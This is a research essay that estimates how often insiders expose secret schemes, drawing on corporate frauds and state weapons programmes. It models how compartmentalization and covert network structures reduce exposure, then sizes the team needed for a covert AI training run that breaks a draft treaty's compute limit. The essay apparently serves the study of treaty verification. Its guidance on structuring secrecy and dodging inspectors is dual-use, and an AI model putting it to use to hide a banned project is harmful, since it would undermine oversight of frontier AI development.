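Many people inside and outside Siemens knew something about its bribery before the authorities stopped it. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2008), the company made at least 4,283 bribe payments to officials around the world between 2001 and 2007, totalling about $1.4 billion. Until 1999, German law did not forbid bribing foreign officials and even let companies deduct the bribes from their taxes. After the law changed, those involved had to keep the practice secret.

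Warnings reached the top of Siemens repeatedly. In 2000 the legal department told the finance chief and the chairman of the supervisory board about accounts that did not appear in the company's books. In 2003 the outside auditor KPMG queried €4.12 million in cash that employees had taken to Nigeria. A company lawyer investigated for one day, reported that the employees had admitted it was not an isolated event, and warned of possible crimes. The finance chief reviewed the report but disciplined no one. In 2004 an Italian judge wrote that Siemens seemed to regard bribery at least as a possible business strategy, and Siemens agreed to a plea bargain in Italy. Staff in its communications division kept paying bribes until Munich prosecutors raided the company's offices in November 2006.

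By 2004, an auditor, an Italian court and several senior managers each knew part of the truth. In the Italian case, which concerned one division, Siemens was fined €0.5 million, lost €6.2 million in profits and was banned from selling gas turbines in Italy for a year. Partial exposure later brought down the whole scheme at Daihatsu, but it did not at Siemens, probably because nobody with enough power over the company followed it up.

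Madoff's fund lasted for a similar reason, although its regulator received much clearer warnings. He claimed to earn steady returns by trading shares and options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, using new investors' money to pay earlier ones. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at another firm, concluded that the returns could not be genuine and wrote to the SEC several times from 2000. His 2005 submission argued that Madoff was running the world's largest Ponzi scheme. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and had carried out several examinations and investigations, but had never checked with an independent party whether Madoff had made the trades.

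Markopolos was an outsider, and none of the people who helped fake the records at Madoff's firm exposed the fund. It collapsed in December 2008, when frightened investors tried to withdraw billions of dollars it did not have. Madoff confessed to his two sons, who worked in another part of the firm, and they reported him within a day. They are the only insiders known to have reported the fund, and by most accounts they had only just learned of the fraud.

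### Guilt, money and fear

People who had taken part in these schemes could not report them without incriminating themselves. At Volkswagen, shared guilt seems to have discouraged honesty even after the fraud was exposed. When a German court convicted four former managers in May 2025, the judge complained that some witnesses had deliberately given false or imprecise evidence, partly because they had been involved. According to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), one of the four was the first employee to admit the fraud to the American authorities, but he still received a suspended sentence.

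But Smith and Owens were guilty too, and so was the Volkswagen engineer who raised the alarm in 2011. Guilt can stop deterring people once they expect the scheme to be exposed and think they will do better by cooperating. At HealthSouth, 15 executives had pleaded guilty within ten months. Of the first five sentenced, one received five months in prison and four received probation, according to American Medical News' *First HealthSouth sentences handed down* (2004). Volkswagen offered its own witnesses an amnesty, according to NDTV (2016), but only after the scandal broke.

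Money is a plausible reason for silence among senior staff. After a court case, Siemens let two managers who had arranged bribes in Italy retire early with full benefits, and their division's finance chief left with €1.8 million. The SEC concluded that employees could expect the company to look after them if the authorities caught them. But when an employee in Siemens's financial audit department questioned suspicious internal accounts in 2004, the company eased him out of his job and gave him "special projects" to do at home until he left in 2005. Colleagues who knew of both outcomes had reason to stay silent.

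Pay explains less about the behavior of lower-ranking insiders. One assistant vice-president who pleaded guilty at HealthSouth earned $74,000 a year and had received $30,000 in bonuses since 2001, a small reward for risking prison. She may have been motivated more by fear of losing her salary than by hope of a much larger one. Theranos is the clearest evidence that money isn't always enough to keep insiders quiet, since Shultz and Cheung left promising jobs there. However, they were also early in their careers and had no part in planning the fraud, so they had less to lose than a finance chief.

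Fear discouraged insiders from reporting in several cases. The former finance chiefs of HealthSouth testified that they knew they were doing wrong, but CFO magazine reports that most of them felt unable to report it or even to leave. The chair of the Daihatsu committee said that people under heavy pressure to deliver results "couldn't report issues further up the chain of command". At Theranos, lawyers pursued Shultz, and his family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on his defence, but he did not withdraw what he had said.

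Volkswagen's engineers objected in emails and meetings for years, so intimidation alone does not easily explain why they kept the secret. They may have feared what would happen if they went outside the company, but it is just as possible that they no longer felt responsible once they had raised the problem with a supervisor and a superior had made the decision. The German judge described a strongly hierarchical organization in which many people had divided the work among themselves, and people in such an organization could easily feel that way.

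### Obscurity, routine and partial knowledge

A secret may also last because outsiders cannot understand it. Engine software is hard to inspect, and regulators looked only at how Volkswagen's cars behaved in a known test. This technical obscurity delayed discovery from outside, but it cannot explain why the engineers, who understood the software, stayed silent. Two frauds that did not depend on obscure technology lasted about as long as Volkswagen's or longer. HealthSouth's executives replaced one number with a larger one, and Madoff's returns looked impossible to an analyst who tried to reproduce them.

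In some offices, wrongdoing had become an ordinary part of the job. Foley & Lardner (2008), a law firm that summarized the American charges, quotes prosecutors who called bribery at Siemens "nothing less than standard operating procedure". Employees could fill suitcases with money at the company's cash desks, and accountants recorded payments under a tax-law term that meant "useful expenditures". A new employee in such a department would have learned the practice from colleagues who considered it normal.

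Volkswagen's managers may have seen their cheating as a minor regulatory risk. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Complaint for Civil Penalties* quotes a court filing in which the company noted that the largest earlier American fine for such violations was barely $91 per vehicle. With fines that low, an engineer might have seen the defeat device as a commercial gamble rather than a crime worth reporting.

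People can know a practice is wrong even when it has become routine. At Siemens, managers often signed approvals for large cash withdrawals on removable sticky notes so that no record of their names would remain. At Volkswagen, supervisors ordered engineers to destroy a document. Routine seems to have made the wrongdoing easier to live with, but these precautions indicate that the staff closest to it still knew outsiders would object.

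Many others knew too little to report anything. According to Foley & Lardner, Siemens kept cost sheets listing payments that many employees partly understood to be bribes. A clerk who saw such a sheet might have suspected a bribe without knowing who received it or for what. Madoff kept the fake fund on a different floor from his real trading business, and most of the trading staff seem not to have known about it. HealthSouth had 51,000 employees, but few worked on its central accounts.

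Some of HealthSouth's other employees were willing to report suspected fraud. In a civil complaint for investors, the law firm BLB&G alleged that staff had complained to supervisors about improper billing, and it listed four whistleblower suits under the US law that rewards people for reporting fraud against the government. These employees sued over what they could see for themselves, and the possible reward may have helped. The false accounts remained hidden from them, so they could hardly have reported those.

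Partial knowledge does not explain why the Volkswagen scheme stayed secret, because whole groups of engineers knew exactly what the software was for. The scheme lasted nine years without anyone reporting it to an outside authority, and it is the most relevant case for a small technical team in which everyone understands the project. Partial knowledge also did not prevent reporting at Theranos, where Shultz and Cheung knew only part of what was wrong and still reported it.

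### Where a report could go

At Volkswagen, HealthSouth and Siemens, an employee who reported the scheme up the chain of command would eventually reach someone who already knew. Compliance staff were not always a better choice. Siemens's compliance office had to defend the company as well as prevent violations, and it had only a part-time head and at most six full-time lawyers. Siemens employees had good reason to doubt that an internal report would achieve anything.

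Any Volkswagen engineer could have written to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and any HealthSouth accountant to the SEC. The record does not show whether they did not think of this, did not trust the authority or preferred not to report. For German engineers, reporting to a foreign regulator might also have felt like betraying the company to another country. Mistrust of a regulator can be justified, as in Madoff's case, where the SEC received good evidence and misjudged it. Theranos's former staff approached two regulators and a journalist.

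Of the possible reasons for silence, the six cases most strongly support the lack of a recipient who would act. For years, Volkswagen and Siemens ignored employees who raised concerns, while the HealthSouth fraud collapsed soon after Smith, a participant, gave prosecutors evidence they could test. But the comparison is partly circular, because a recipient may be judged good only because the report succeeded. Smith was also a much better witness than most employees could be, because he had helped run the fraud.

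The remaining reasons worked together, and the record doesn't show how much each one mattered. A HealthSouth finance chief was guilty, well paid and afraid. Removing one reason might have made no difference while the others remained, so a single measure, such as legal protection from dismissal, may not be enough to make insiders talk.

### A crude corporate leak rate

The six cases allow a rough estimate of the per-person leak rate, *p*, which is the number of exposures that insiders caused divided by the total person-years that insiders knew the secrets. Ten people who keep a secret for five years contribute fifty person-years.

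The headcounts are the weakest data in the following table. The low counts for Volkswagen, HealthSouth, Madoff and Theranos are the highest numbers that the records support, and the high counts are guesses that allow for people who were never charged. The SEC linked Siemens's bribes to 332 projects and sales, so the low count assumes about one informed employee for each and the high count about six. Both counts for Daihatsu are guesses about how many people knew at any one time.

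| Case | Years | Low count | High count | Person-years | Exposure by an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 9 | 40 | 200 | 360–1,800 | No |
| HealthSouth | 7 | 16 | 60 | 112–420 | Yes |
| Siemens | 8 | 300 | 2,000 | 2,400–16,000 | No |
| Daihatsu | 34 | 10 | 50 | 340–1,700 | Yes |
| Madoff | 16 | 15 | 30 | 240–480 | No |
| Theranos | 2 | 5 | 50 | 10–100 | Yes |
| All six | | | | 3,462–20,500 | 3 |

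Three exposures in 3,462 person-years give a *p* of about 0.09 per cent a year, and three in 20,500 give about 0.015 per cent. Siemens accounts for more than two-thirds of the person-years in both totals. It is also the case least like a small team with a single secret, because its bribery consisted of hundreds of separate deals. Excluding Siemens raises the estimate to between 0.07 and 0.28 per cent.

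For fifty informed insiders, the lowest of these rates gives a hazard of 0.7 per cent a year and a 4 per cent chance of exposure within five years, while the highest gives 14 per cent and 51 per cent. All of these rates lie between Grimes's preferred rate of 0.0004 per cent and the 0.44 per cent that his method gives for the FBI's hair analysts.

The estimates also depend on what counts as exposure by an insider. A Volkswagen employee told regulators the truth, but outside tests had already led them to investigate. Madoff confessed because his fund had run out of money. Counting both cases would raise the number of exposures from three to five, and the highest estimate from 0.28 to 0.47 per cent. Even if every headcount were exact, three events are so few that chance alone could easily make the estimate three times too low or five times too high.

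Two selection biases affect the estimated rate in opposite directions. The first makes it too low, because these cases are famous partly for lasting so long, and a fraud that an employee reported after three months would not be among them. One correction is to treat the sample as if it included only schemes that survived for five years, by ignoring the first five years of each case and dropping Theranos, which did not last that long. Without Siemens, this leaves two exposures in 647 to 2,700 person-years, a rate of 0.07 to 0.31 per cent, which is almost the same as before. The correction is only partial because Daihatsu and Madoff stand out for lasting far longer than five years.

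Schemes that no one exposed are missing from the sample, which makes the estimated rate too high. If only a third of schemes are exposed, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for frauds at large companies, and the hidden ones are similar in size and length, the true rate is about a third of the estimate. The range without Siemens would then fall to between 0.02 and 0.09 per cent. Nobody knows how large either bias is in this sample, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

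## How compartmentalization limits exposure and what it costs

The corporate leak rates are for people who knew what was going on. Compartmentalization keeps that group small, even when an organization employs many more people, because most of them never learn what their work is for. But it slows the work, and a few people still know nearly everything.

### How dividing the work changes the arithmetic

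Compartmentalization usually starts with need-to-know access, under which people may see a document or enter a room only if their task requires it, however senior they are. Managers then split the work among separate teams, which pass each other parts or results without explaining the reasons behind them. Because staff still wonder what they are making, managers give them a cover explanation that fits what they can see. A few integrators, who know how the teams' work connects, make the parts fit together.

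At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, many machine operators watched meters and turned knobs without learning what the machines produced. An operator who talked about her job could describe the meters and her shifts but could not reveal the bomb project, so a spy who recruited her would have gained little. She also had no reason to object to the weapon, because she did not know she was helping to build one.

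The effective number of insiders gives less weight to people who know only part of a secret. Suppose sixty people work on a secret project. If all of them know everything, the effective number is 60. If ten know everything and each of the other fifty could reveal only a tenth as much, it is 10 + 50 × 0.1, or 15. At an assumed leak rate of 1 per cent a year for a fully informed insider, the chance of exposure within two years falls from 70 to 26 per cent.

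The following table shows how the result changes with other weights and a larger inner group.

| Who knows what | Effective insiders | Chance of exposure in two years |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 know everything | 60 | 70% |
| 10 know everything, 50 count one half | 35 | 50% |
| 20 know everything, 40 count one tenth | 24 | 38% |
| 10 know everything, 50 count one tenth | 15 | 26% |
| 10 know everything, 50 count nothing | 10 | 18% |

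Once the outer group knows little, most of the remaining risk comes from the ten people in the inner group. Telling the other fifty nothing would reduce the risk by only eight more percentage points, while doubling the inner group would increase it by twelve.

The weights also depend on who receives the leak. A tenth may be about right for a newspaper, which needs a complete story. An inspector with the power to enter buildings needs only a lead. At Daihatsu, for example, a report about one kind of test led investigators to many others. If the leak goes to an inspector, the same fifty people might count for half each, and compartmentalization would then lower the two-year risk only from 70 to 50 per cent.

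### Models of trust and communication

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) treats secrecy as a question of who holds damaging information about whom. Members of a criminal group cannot sue one another for breaking a promise. If Ann tells Bob where she lives or gives him evidence against her, he can punish her for letting the group down, so she is more likely to do her share. But if the authorities catch Bob, they find Ann too.

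Suppose that each of four members has a 25 per cent chance of getting caught directly. If none of them holds information about another, each member's total risk stays at 25 per cent. If they form two pairs whose members can expose each other, the risk rises to 44 per cent, because each member is caught when either partner is. If all four can expose one another, it is 68 per cent. Pairs add the least risk of any arrangement that gives everyone a partner who can hold them to their word. When members are about equally likely to get caught, the best arrangement is therefore either pairs or no exchange of information at all.

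Unequal risks of getting caught favour a hierarchy. In an example from Baccara and Bar-Isaac, A and B each have a 25 per cent chance of getting caught, while C and D each have a higher one. C could entrust damaging information to D or to both A and B. The chance that the authorities catch at least one of A and B is about 44 per cent, so C is safer with them if D's own risk is higher than that. D is likewise safer with A and B if C's risk is above 44 per cent. A and B then become the hub of the organization.

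In a second version of the model, detection depends on activity, as when police watch for drug sales, so the best hub is someone who does none of the visible work. In the four-person example, each working member produces a benefit of 1 and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, which would cost the group 2. Three workers around an idle hub produce a net benefit of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for two pairs in which everyone works. The paper gives 3 for the hub because it leaves out the workers' own risk, but the hub arrangement has the higher net benefit either way.

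Baccara and Bar-Isaac also consider how an authority should divide its surveillance among a group's members. If watching everyone equally would lead the group to organize itself in pairs, the authority can do better by ignoring one member and watching the others equally. The group then forms a hierarchy around the unwatched member, which sustains less cooperation. This advice assumes that members know who is being watched and that the authority wants to weaken the group rather than find it, so it is of little use to a regulator who does not yet know whether a hidden project exists. The model also leaves out members who report out of conscience, so it describes how far exposure spreads after a first failure but not how often first failures occur.

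In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) looked for the communication network that best balances secrecy against efficient coordination. If every member is equally likely to be exposed, the best network is either a star, in which everyone communicates through one central person, or one in which everyone talks to everyone else. Which is better depends on how likely outsiders are to detect a conversation.

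Suppose that ten people share a secret and that exposing one of them reveals everyone that person talks to. In a star, where everyone talks only to the person at the centre, exposing an outer member reveals two people and exposing the centre reveals all ten, for an average of 2.8. In a ring, where each person talks only to two neighbours, the average is 3. The star is slightly safer, and a message needs at most two steps to reach anyone, compared with five in the ring. If outsiders hardly ever detect conversations, extra contacts add little risk and everyone may as well talk to everyone.

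The star loses its advantage if the person in the middle is the most likely to attract attention. If the centre accounted for half of all exposures, the average number of people revealed would rise from 2.8 to 6. When exposure depends on a person's place in the network, Lindelauf and colleagues find that the best structure resembles a reinforced ring or a wheel. When they judge communication by its worst case rather than its average, small groups joined at a centre, like the wings of a windmill, are close to the best structure. *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), an earlier version, describes the preferred networks as cell-like.

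Researchers have rarely tested these models against real groups. Oliver (2014), in *Covert networks*, reviewed the research and found little agreement and a shortage of data. Most studies covered single groups or the people around a single event, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which may not be typical. She also warned against describing such networks as if someone had designed them, since there was no evidence that members could plan the whole network or even see it. That objection applies less to a company or a government agency, where managers decide who works with whom.

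### Cartels with simple and complex work

The best-known test of these ideas is a 1993 study of price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner compared the networks behind three of the schemes, according to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. The wider conspiracy involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines.

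Switchgear and transformers came in regular orders that were easy to share out. Those two schemes needed little direction, and a buffer separated senior executives from the people below them. Time's *Corporations* describes one bid-rigging method, a "phase of the moon" system that set each firm's turn to bid low. A fixed rotation like this replaces many conversations, but it works only for routine decisions.

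Turbines required harder and more ambiguous decisions. In a lawful business, such work usually goes best when the people doing it can decide among themselves. Baker and Faulkner found that the turbine scheme was instead the most centralized of the three. The need for secrecy had outweighed efficiency, but the work was complex enough that top executives still had to make contacts they could have avoided in a routine scheme. Top executives in the turbine scheme were more likely to be convicted.

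Being central to a conspiracy raised the chance of conviction most, and taking part in a decentralized one came next. The second result seems to contradict the idea that a loose structure protects its members, perhaps because more of them had to deal with competitors themselves. But convictions measure how strong the evidence was once the authorities were investigating, and all three schemes came to light in the same period, so the study cannot show which structure would have stayed secret longest. Some executives also testified against their colleagues in return for immunity, and according to Time, their evidence completed the government's case.

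A later cartel, among makers of the graphite electrodes that steelmakers use to melt scrap, made a similar compromise. It lasted from about 1992 to 1998 and raised prices by around 45 per cent. In *How a cartel operates*, Ponce and Roldán (2017) used European Commission records to reconstruct who met whom. They found that members had relatively little contact with one another, and that the instigators coordinated the others from positions that kept them out of sight. They suggest that this caution may have limited how well the cartel worked. The investigation began with a complaint from a customer, who did not need to know anything about the cartel's internal structure.

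### Four state programmes

Governments have used compartmentalization on a much larger scale. The following table compares the Manhattan Project, Bletchley Park (where Britain read German coded messages during the Second World War), South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, and Biopreparat (a network of Soviet institutes that developed biological weapons behind a front of civilian research). The staff figures are approximate, and nobody has counted exactly how many people understood the purpose of any of the four.

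| Programme | Staff | Who understood the purpose | Hidden from | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 129,000 at peak | A small minority, including the scientists at Los Alamos | The public | 3 years, to 1945 |
| Bletchley Park | 9,000 at peak | Many knew the general purpose, few the results | Germany | The whole war |
| | | | The British public | About 30 years, to 1974 |
| South Africa | 300 at the weapons plant | Probably most of the weapons staff | The public | About 15 years, to 1993 |
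| Biopreparat | 30,000 at peak | Directors and weapons scientists | Western governments, which had suspicions but little proof | About 15 years, to 1989 |

The Manhattan Project, the usual example of a huge secret that held, was kept from the American public but not from Soviet intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how the authorities watched all communication between Los Alamos and the outside world and let staff discuss their work only with their closest colleagues.

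*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that the Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first nuclear test. The second copy reassured the Soviets that the first was not an American deception. Both men worked at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had persuaded the army to let scientists discuss their work fairly freely. They also reported on methods of separating uranium, which was done at Oak Ridge. The strict compartments there could not protect information that people at Los Alamos also had.

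Vetting did not keep these spies out. According to AI Frontiers, the FBI investigated everyone who worked on the project. Yet Fuchs had been a Communist Party activist in Germany, and Hall was a communist who had organized workers while at college. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes the failure to the wartime need for scarce talent and the division of counterintelligence among several agencies. It adds that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage. If so, secrecy worked better against their main concern, domestic oversight, than against spies.

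Bletchley Park had a similar record. Germany never discovered that Britain was reading its messages, but John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union. The British public learned little until Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a book in 1974. If 9,000 people kept quiet for 29 years after the war, there was one public exposure in about 260,000 person-years, or a rate of 0.0004 per cent per person per year. This estimate does not account for deaths and includes people who knew very little. Most of the staff were also proud of the work and saw no wrong to report, so their silence is weak evidence that people would keep quiet about a project they might consider dangerous.

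South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was a shallow secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States. South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure but went on to build six bombs. It dismantled them around 1990, and President F. W. de Klerk announced this in 1993. Because the government chose when to make the announcement, the case shows only that the programme could be kept from the public at least until then.

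Biopreparat most resembles a prohibited AI project, because its biological weapons work violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. Its legitimate work on vaccines and drugs gave junior staff a believable explanation for much of what they saw. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the outbreak did not reveal Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, gave the decisive account after he defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organization's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described far more.

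Both men belonged to the small group that could explain how the parts fitted together. Thousands of less informed staff had not exposed the programme, which is consistent with the idea that exposure depends on the effective number of insiders. The case is not strong evidence for that idea, because senior scientists could also travel abroad more easily and Western governments had more reason to believe them. Pasechnik's account did not end the programme. Moscow kept denying it while Britain and the United States pressed for inspections, and the Russian government admitted it only in 1992.

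### Leak rates among vetted staff

Governments vet the people they trust with secrets and can imprison those who talk, so their records might give a lower limit for *p*. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses a database kept by PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies the reliability of staff with access to secrets. The database covers 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences, 67 of whom began in 1990 or later.

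That is about 2.6 new offenders a year. Roughly four million Americans held security clearances in the mid-2010s. Using that number for the whole period gives a rate of about 0.00006 per cent a year, or one offender for every 1.5 million clearance holders. Leaks to the press are more common. Aftergood obtained figures showing that US agencies referred 120 leaks of classified information to the Justice Department in 2017 and 88 in 2018. The average of 104 a year among four million clearance holders gives a rate of 0.0026 per cent.

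The Manhattan Project provides two more estimates of the leak rate. If it employed an average of 100,000 people over three years, its 1,500 recorded leaks amount to 0.5 per cent per person per year. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, Oscar Seborer and David Greenglass, a machinist. If 2,000 people there understood the work and stayed for two years, four spies amount to 0.1 per cent per person per year. The following table applies each rate to a group of fifty.

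| Events counted | Assumed population | Rate per person per year | Chance of at least one event in two years among 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage and related offences, 1990–2015 | 4 million clearance holders | 0.00006% | 0.006% |
| Leak referrals, 2017–2018 | 4 million clearance holders | 0.0026% | 0.3% |
| Known Soviet spies at Los Alamos | 2,000 informed staff | 0.1% | 10% |
| All recorded Manhattan Project leaks | 100,000 staff | 0.5% | 39% |

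The first two rates are far too low to use for a small, fully informed team. A clearance allows someone to receive secrets but does not show that they know any worth revealing. Many holders guard buildings, repair equipment or rarely open a classified file. Dividing by all clearance holders repeats the mistake of counting every NSA employee as an insider to PRISM.

The numerators are too small as well. The espionage database draws on open sources, and according to a 2002 PERSEREC report quoted by History News Network, government records include more cases that remain classified. The database also omits spies whom nobody has caught, and some who began shortly before 2015 will have been discovered since. Referrals cover only leaks that an agency noticed and chose to report. An agency may not report a leak because it wants to avoid drawing attention to it or suspects that a senior official authorized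 it.

Other errors inflate the rates. Herbig includes people who broke export laws or stole trade secrets, and a growing share of offenders had no clearance. Only three-quarters of the recent offenders passed anything on. One person can also cause several referrals. These errors are small, however, compared with the uncertainty over how many clearance holders know something that matters.

The Los Alamos figure is the most useful of the four because most of the people it counts knew the purpose of the work. It falls within the range for the corporate cases excluding Siemens, which is 0.07 to 0.28 per cent. That agreement may be a coincidence, since the headcount is an assumption and the leaks were of different kinds. The corporate insiders exposed wrongdoing, while the spies gave information to a foreign state that wanted it.

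Herbig's findings on motive suggest how well state records might apply to a secret company project. Of the spies who began in 1990 or later, 68 per cent received no payment, and 60 per cent volunteered rather than were recruited. Money was a motive for 28 per cent and divided loyalties for 22 per cent. A company can outbid a rival employer, but it has less influence over an employee who feels loyal to another country or a cause. It also cannot threaten staff with an espionage charge for reporting a crime, although it may sue them or end their careers.

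### What compartments cost

People work less efficiently when they aren't allowed to talk to one another. Fifty people can form 1,225 pairs. If managers divide them into five teams of ten and forbid conversations between teams, only 225 of those pairs can discuss their work. Any question for another team has to go through an integrator, who may be busy or may not understand it. Two teams may solve the same problem separately, or one may repeat an experiment that has already failed for the other.

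Workers who do not know the purpose of their work also cannot use their judgement. Richard Feynman, a physicist who took charge of a computing group at Los Alamos, recalled that its young recruits had spent nine months working through three problems without knowing what the numbers meant. He got permission to tell them. They then devised better methods, worked through the night without supervision and solved nine problems in three months. Feynman mainly credited the improvement to their knowing what they were doing, though it probably had other causes too, such as practice.

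Keeping workers ignorant can be dangerous too. Feynman also described how staff at Oak Ridge stored uranium solutions in quantities that could have set off a chain reaction. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but security rules had kept them from learning that a much smaller amount would be dangerous in water. They could not have spotted the error themselves, and a physicist visiting from Los Alamos noticed it.

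Slower work also gives a secret more time to come out. In the constant-rate model, exposure depends on the effective number of insiders multiplied by the years the secret has to last. Reducing the effective number from 60 to 15 therefore cuts the risk as long as the project takes less than four times as long. At a leak rate of 1 per cent, extending a two-year project to three years would raise the risk from 26 to 36 per cent, still well below the 70 per cent risk with 60 effective insiders over two years. But at the ninefold difference in speed that Feynman reported, the project would take 18 years and the risk would be 93 per cent. Compartmentalization therefore helps most when the work divides naturally into routine parts. Research in which each result changes what everyone else should do next is harder to divide without delays that outweigh the benefit of having fewer insiders.

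Strict security can also drive away the people a project needs. Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted in AI Frontiers, expects that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in isolation in rural North Dakota. Those who leave take what they know with them, and their replacements add to the number of insiders.

### Where compartments fail

Integrators are the most obvious weakness, because they know how the parts fit together and the organization needs them. An authority also has more reason to believe them than other insiders. In the example of sixty people, the ten integrators make up two-thirds of the effective number. If an authority could offer protection or a reward to only a few people, it would gain most by offering it to integrators, though Pasechnik's case suggests that it might wait years for one to come forward.

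Other people may have wide access without working on the project. Edward Snowden worked for contractors as a systems administrator, maintaining computers that held files from many NSA programmes. He would have counted for almost nothing in a chart of who worked on each programme, but he could copy documents about dozens of them, which gave him the proof that earlier NSA whistleblowers had lacked. Auditors, lawyers, security officers and executives' assistants can have similar access. If three such people join the project of sixty and can read everything, the effective number rises from 15 to 18.

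The NSA changed its rules after Edward Snowden's leaks. Anne Neuberger, who became its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognize the threat from trusted insiders. It now requires two authorized people to approve sensitive actions, monitors staff for unusual behaviour and conducts independent audits. These measures make it harder for one administrator to copy files unnoticed. They do not affect what people remember, and the staff who monitor and audit may become insiders too.

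Outsiders can also combine information that an organization has kept separate. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. On 11 August 1945 the United States released the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project that deliberately left out some details. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the Soviets used it as a general guide and filled some of the gaps with material from spies. One spy had supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge and another information about a Canadian reactor, so the Soviets could also compare sites whose staff were not allowed to share information with each other.

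An inspector who can interview staff could combine fragments in the same way. Suppose that five teams of ten people each hold a different piece of the secret, and the inspector needs all five pieces. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of volunteering their team's piece, the chance of getting all five is less than one in 100,000. If the inspector questions everyone and each person has a 30 per cent chance of answering honestly, the chance rises to 87 per cent. Coaching or fear could make the answers less independent than this calculation assumes, and the inspector must already suspect the organization enough to ask.

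## How many people a covert frontier training project would involve

The size of the teams behind models that companies developed openly is the best guide to how many people a covert AI project would need. Published figures range from about thirty people to more than a thousand. The projects differ in size and ambition, and the figures count different things. Few include workers such as electricians and accountants, who might learn something about a covert project.

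### What contributor lists count

Scher and colleagues collected the number of people credited with six recent models.

| Model | Developer | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |

The lists add up to 2,708 people. Other leading developers, such as Anthropic and xAI, publish too little for a count, so Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff. They add that many people in the field consider a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, critical to frontier development. In a 2025 interview they cite, David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

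Luan estimated how many such people exist, not how many one project needs. If 300 of the 5,000 are critical, and ten companies employ equal shares of these 300 and of the rest, each company has about 30 critical people and 470 other technical staff. If these invented figures are roughly right, "dozens of engineers" describes the core of a leading developer but only a small part of its workforce.

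Contributor lists tend to overstate how many people are needed to train a model and understate how many learn something about the project. A list may credit people who tested the finished model, adapted it to new uses or prepared it for customers. Someone who helped for two weeks may appear beside someone who worked on it for two years. Developers also differ in whom they credit, which may partly explain why Google's list is almost seven times as long as Moonshot AI's. But the lists probably leave out most of the people who built the data centre, delivered the chips or paid the bills.

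Repeating a known result also takes fewer people than achieving it the first time. In Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, OpenAI's chief executive recalls that GPT-4 took "hundreds of people, almost all of OpenAI's effort". Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, concludes from the same conversation that OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. A covert project that copied published methods would have the same advantage, but one that tried to overtake the leading developers would have to solve unsolved problems.

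### A banned run by a company of thirty

The strongest evidence that a small team could be enough comes from Arcee AI, an American company that released a model called Trinity Large in early 2026. According to VentureBeat, Arcee had only 30 people and trained the model in 33 days for about $20 million.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 13 billion of them for each token. A standard approximation of training computation multiplies six by the active parameters and the number of tokens. For Trinity Large, 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. A company of thirty has therefore openly completed a run that the treaty would ban, using about a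 third as much computation as DeepSeek-R1.

A covert equivalent could need more or fewer than thirty people. Thirty is Arcee's whole staff, so it presumably includes some people who did not work on the model. But it presumably leaves out staff at the two partner companies named in the technical report, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI, and whoever ran the 2,048 Nvidia chips. Arcee could also recruit and ask for advice openly. Its interview with the newsletter Interconnects discusses how to build a frontier training team in six months, which would be harder if the work were illegal.

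The case supports the premise that a training run slightly above the proposed limit would take dozens of engineers. It does not show that dozens could match the world's best models. Developers of those models, such as OpenAI and Google, have thousands of engineers, according to VentureBeat. How much harder the second task is would depend on when a ban began and what had already been published by then.

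A covert project would not have to recruit from the leading companies. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that about 1,100 of the 3.3 million employees at 403 IT consultancies had strong machine-learning research skills, with an 80 per cent interval from about 250 to 3,200. Someone with these skills could not necessarily run a frontier training project, but the estimate shows that capable engineers also work in places an authority might not be watching. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier development worldwide.

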